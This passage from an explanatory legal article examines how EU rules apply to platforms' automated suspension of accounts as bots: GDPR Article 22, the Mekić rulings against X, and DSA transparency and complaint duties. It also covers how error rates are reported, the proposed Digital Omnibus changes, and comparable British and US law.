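Mekić sued, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled for him in two cases in July 2024. In the data protection case, it held that the restriction was an automated decision that affected him significantly, partly because he used the account professionally. It required X to give him his data and explain how its system had reached the decision. In the other case, the court found that X had broken its contract with him and its duties under the DSA to give reasons and provide a working point of contact. X had relied on a contract term that let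 it limit access for any reason, which the court considered unfair to consumers. The court awarded him less than two euros for the time he couldn't fully use his paid subscription.

The award was tiny, but the reasoning means that a platform can't avoid Article 22 by choosing a penalty milder than suspension. The table applies the cases to the measures discussed earlier, but its answers are only probable because courts have decided few cases about social media accounts.

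| Measure | Does Article 22 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flag puts Marta's account in a queue | No | Nothing changes for her |
| Software asks her for a code by text message | Probably not, if she can enter it | The effect is small |
| Software hides a professional's account from search | Probably | The Mekić ruling |
| Software suspends an account one minute old | Unclear | The owner loses little except the contract |
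| Software permanently suspends the translator | Yes | She loses her income and her contract |
| A moderator suspends the translator after a real review | No | A person made the decision |

If Article 22 applies, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied. According to Rijo's explainer, a company that considers them a trade secret must take its claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An Austrian court followed this ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

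Facebook's DEC is so complex that it would be hard to explain in full, but the CJEU doesn't require companies to disclose the formula. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a platform could tell Marta that her account would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.83 if she had reposted 20 times a day. Platforms worry that bot operators would learn from such answers, and an operator with a thousand accounts could request a thousand explanations and work out where the threshold is. A platform could reduce this risk by giving ordinary users rounded figures and showing the details only to a court.

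### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to describe their moderation in their terms, including their use of algorithms and human review. Platforms must also apply those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. The proportionality requirement is a good argument for issuing a challenge or making an account read-only before suspending it, though Article 14 doesn't prescribe either step.

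Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their content, limits its visibility or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement must identify the rule and the facts, and disclose whether software made the decision. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* adds that the information must be clear and specific, so a notice that mentions only "unusual activity" would be unlikely to qualify.

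Article 17 seems to cover Marta's suspension, though a platform might argue that the article applies only to content and that it suspended her for how she posted, not what she posted. Her 200 reposts are content, and the platform's objection is that posting them at that rate breaks its terms. Appeals Centre Europe, the dispute body, has already rejected a similar argument about repeated violations.

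Article 17 also exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and the preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. The exception makes sense for spammers, who would use the reasons to improve their next accounts. But a platform that mistakes a small shop for a spam bot will believe the exception applies and give the owner no explanation. She is legally entitled to one, because her posts were not deceptive, but the platform won't know that until she complains. It would be safer to send everyone at least a short statement and a link to the complaint form.

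Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a suspension, free of charge. The DSA allows a platform to suspend an account automatically, but qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and software alone can't decide them. Urbina, the Facebook user whose appeal failed in less than a minute, complained in the United States. If Meta rejected an EU user's complaint that quickly, it would have to explain what its staff had done in that time. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints but must still give reasons for a suspension.

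Article 23, on misuse, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The suspension must follow a warning and last a reasonable time. Platforms must consider each case separately, including how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts they were, how serious they were and what the user intended. Most bots break a platform's terms without posting anything manifestly illegal, so the article doesn't cover them. Platforms must publish how many suspensions they make for misuse, but for the same reason, that number doesn't show how many accounts they suspended as bots.

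The article also requires platforms to stop processing reports from users who, after a warning, frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. This could help against groups that report their opponents as bots, at least when the groups claim that the posts are illegal.

### What counts as an error?

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must report every six months and add information about their moderators' qualifications and languages. Platforms used different formats, categories and periods until a Commission regulation introduced common, machine-readable templates from July 2025. They published the first reports using these templates in February 2026 and the next in August.

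The common format should make it easier to compare platforms, but readers still have to check what each platform counts as an error. If the platform with a million accounts suspends all 37,600 that its detector flags, 19,600 of the suspended accounts belong to people and 18,000 are bots. As in the earlier appeals example, 30% of those people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, while operators appeal for 2% of the bots and always lose.

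| What the platform calls its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| People wrongly suspended, as a share of all people | 2% |
| Wrong classifications, as a share of all accounts | 2.2% |
| Suspensions reversed on appeal, as a share of all suspensions | 13% |
| People, as a share of suspended accounts | 52% |
| Suspensions reversed on appeal, as a share of appeals | 75% |

All five figures describe the same detector and the same mistakes. The fourth is the most useful for deciding whether the platform should suspend accounts automatically, but calculating it requires rechecking a sample of suspensions. A platform can calculate the third from its ordinary records.

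An average error rate for all automated moderation can also hide a bad bot detector. If software removes 10 million copies of known spam with an error rate of 0.1% and suspends 37,600 accounts with an error rate of 52%, the combined rate is 0.3%. Platforms should report suspensions separately from deleted posts, and bot suspensions separately from other suspensions.

Published figures can change as well. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, came out on 1 April, less than five weeks after the first version. Citations of such reports should therefore include the version. Outsiders can also check the figures in other ways, since very large platforms must pass an independent audit every year and approved researchers can request internal data. An auditor would learn far more by rechecking 1,000 suspended accounts than by checking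 that the platform had filled in the template correctly.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may soon make automatic suspensions easier to justify. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions.

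The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, didn't go that far. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that they dropped the change to Article 22's basic structure. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions.

But the May draft still proposes to loosen the contract exception. According to its preamble, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Currently, a suspended user can argue that automatic suspension wasn't necessary because the platform's moderators could have reviewed her account. The new wording would make that argument much weaker. She would keep the right to reach a human and contest the decision, so the change would mainly allow more suspensions before review.

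None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 the existing Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

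### Britain and the United States

Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that involve sensitive data. A platform must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The new rules define a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so British platforms still have to consider what their moderators do. The EU starts from a ban on such decisions, but in Britain someone like Marta would usually have to object before anyone had to review her account.

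In the United States, platforms have wide freedom to suspend accounts, with or without human review. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a suspended user usually can't claim that a platform violated her freedom of speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects platforms from many lawsuits over moderation.

*Murphy v. Twitter*, a 2021 California appeal court decision, shows how hard such a suspension is to challenge. Twitter had permanently suspended the writer Meghan Murphy over posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had broken its contract and its promises to users, but the court held that Section 230 barred her claims. It also noted that Twitter's terms let the company suspend accounts at any time for any or no reason. The Amsterdam court refused to let Twitter rely on a similar term against Mekić.

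Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited moderation by large platforms and required them to explain some decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts. The majority wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feed can be protected speech, which makes it harder for states to control those choices. Suspending an account as a bot may be less expressive than removing a political opinion, so a state might have more freedom to require notice and appeals for bot suspensions.

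American users can sometimes sue a company that breaks a specific promise, and states can regulate particular kinds of automated decision. California's rules on such decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover jobs and contract work, loans, housing, education and healthcare. They may help a driver deactivated by an app, but probably not someone who loses an ordinary social media account.
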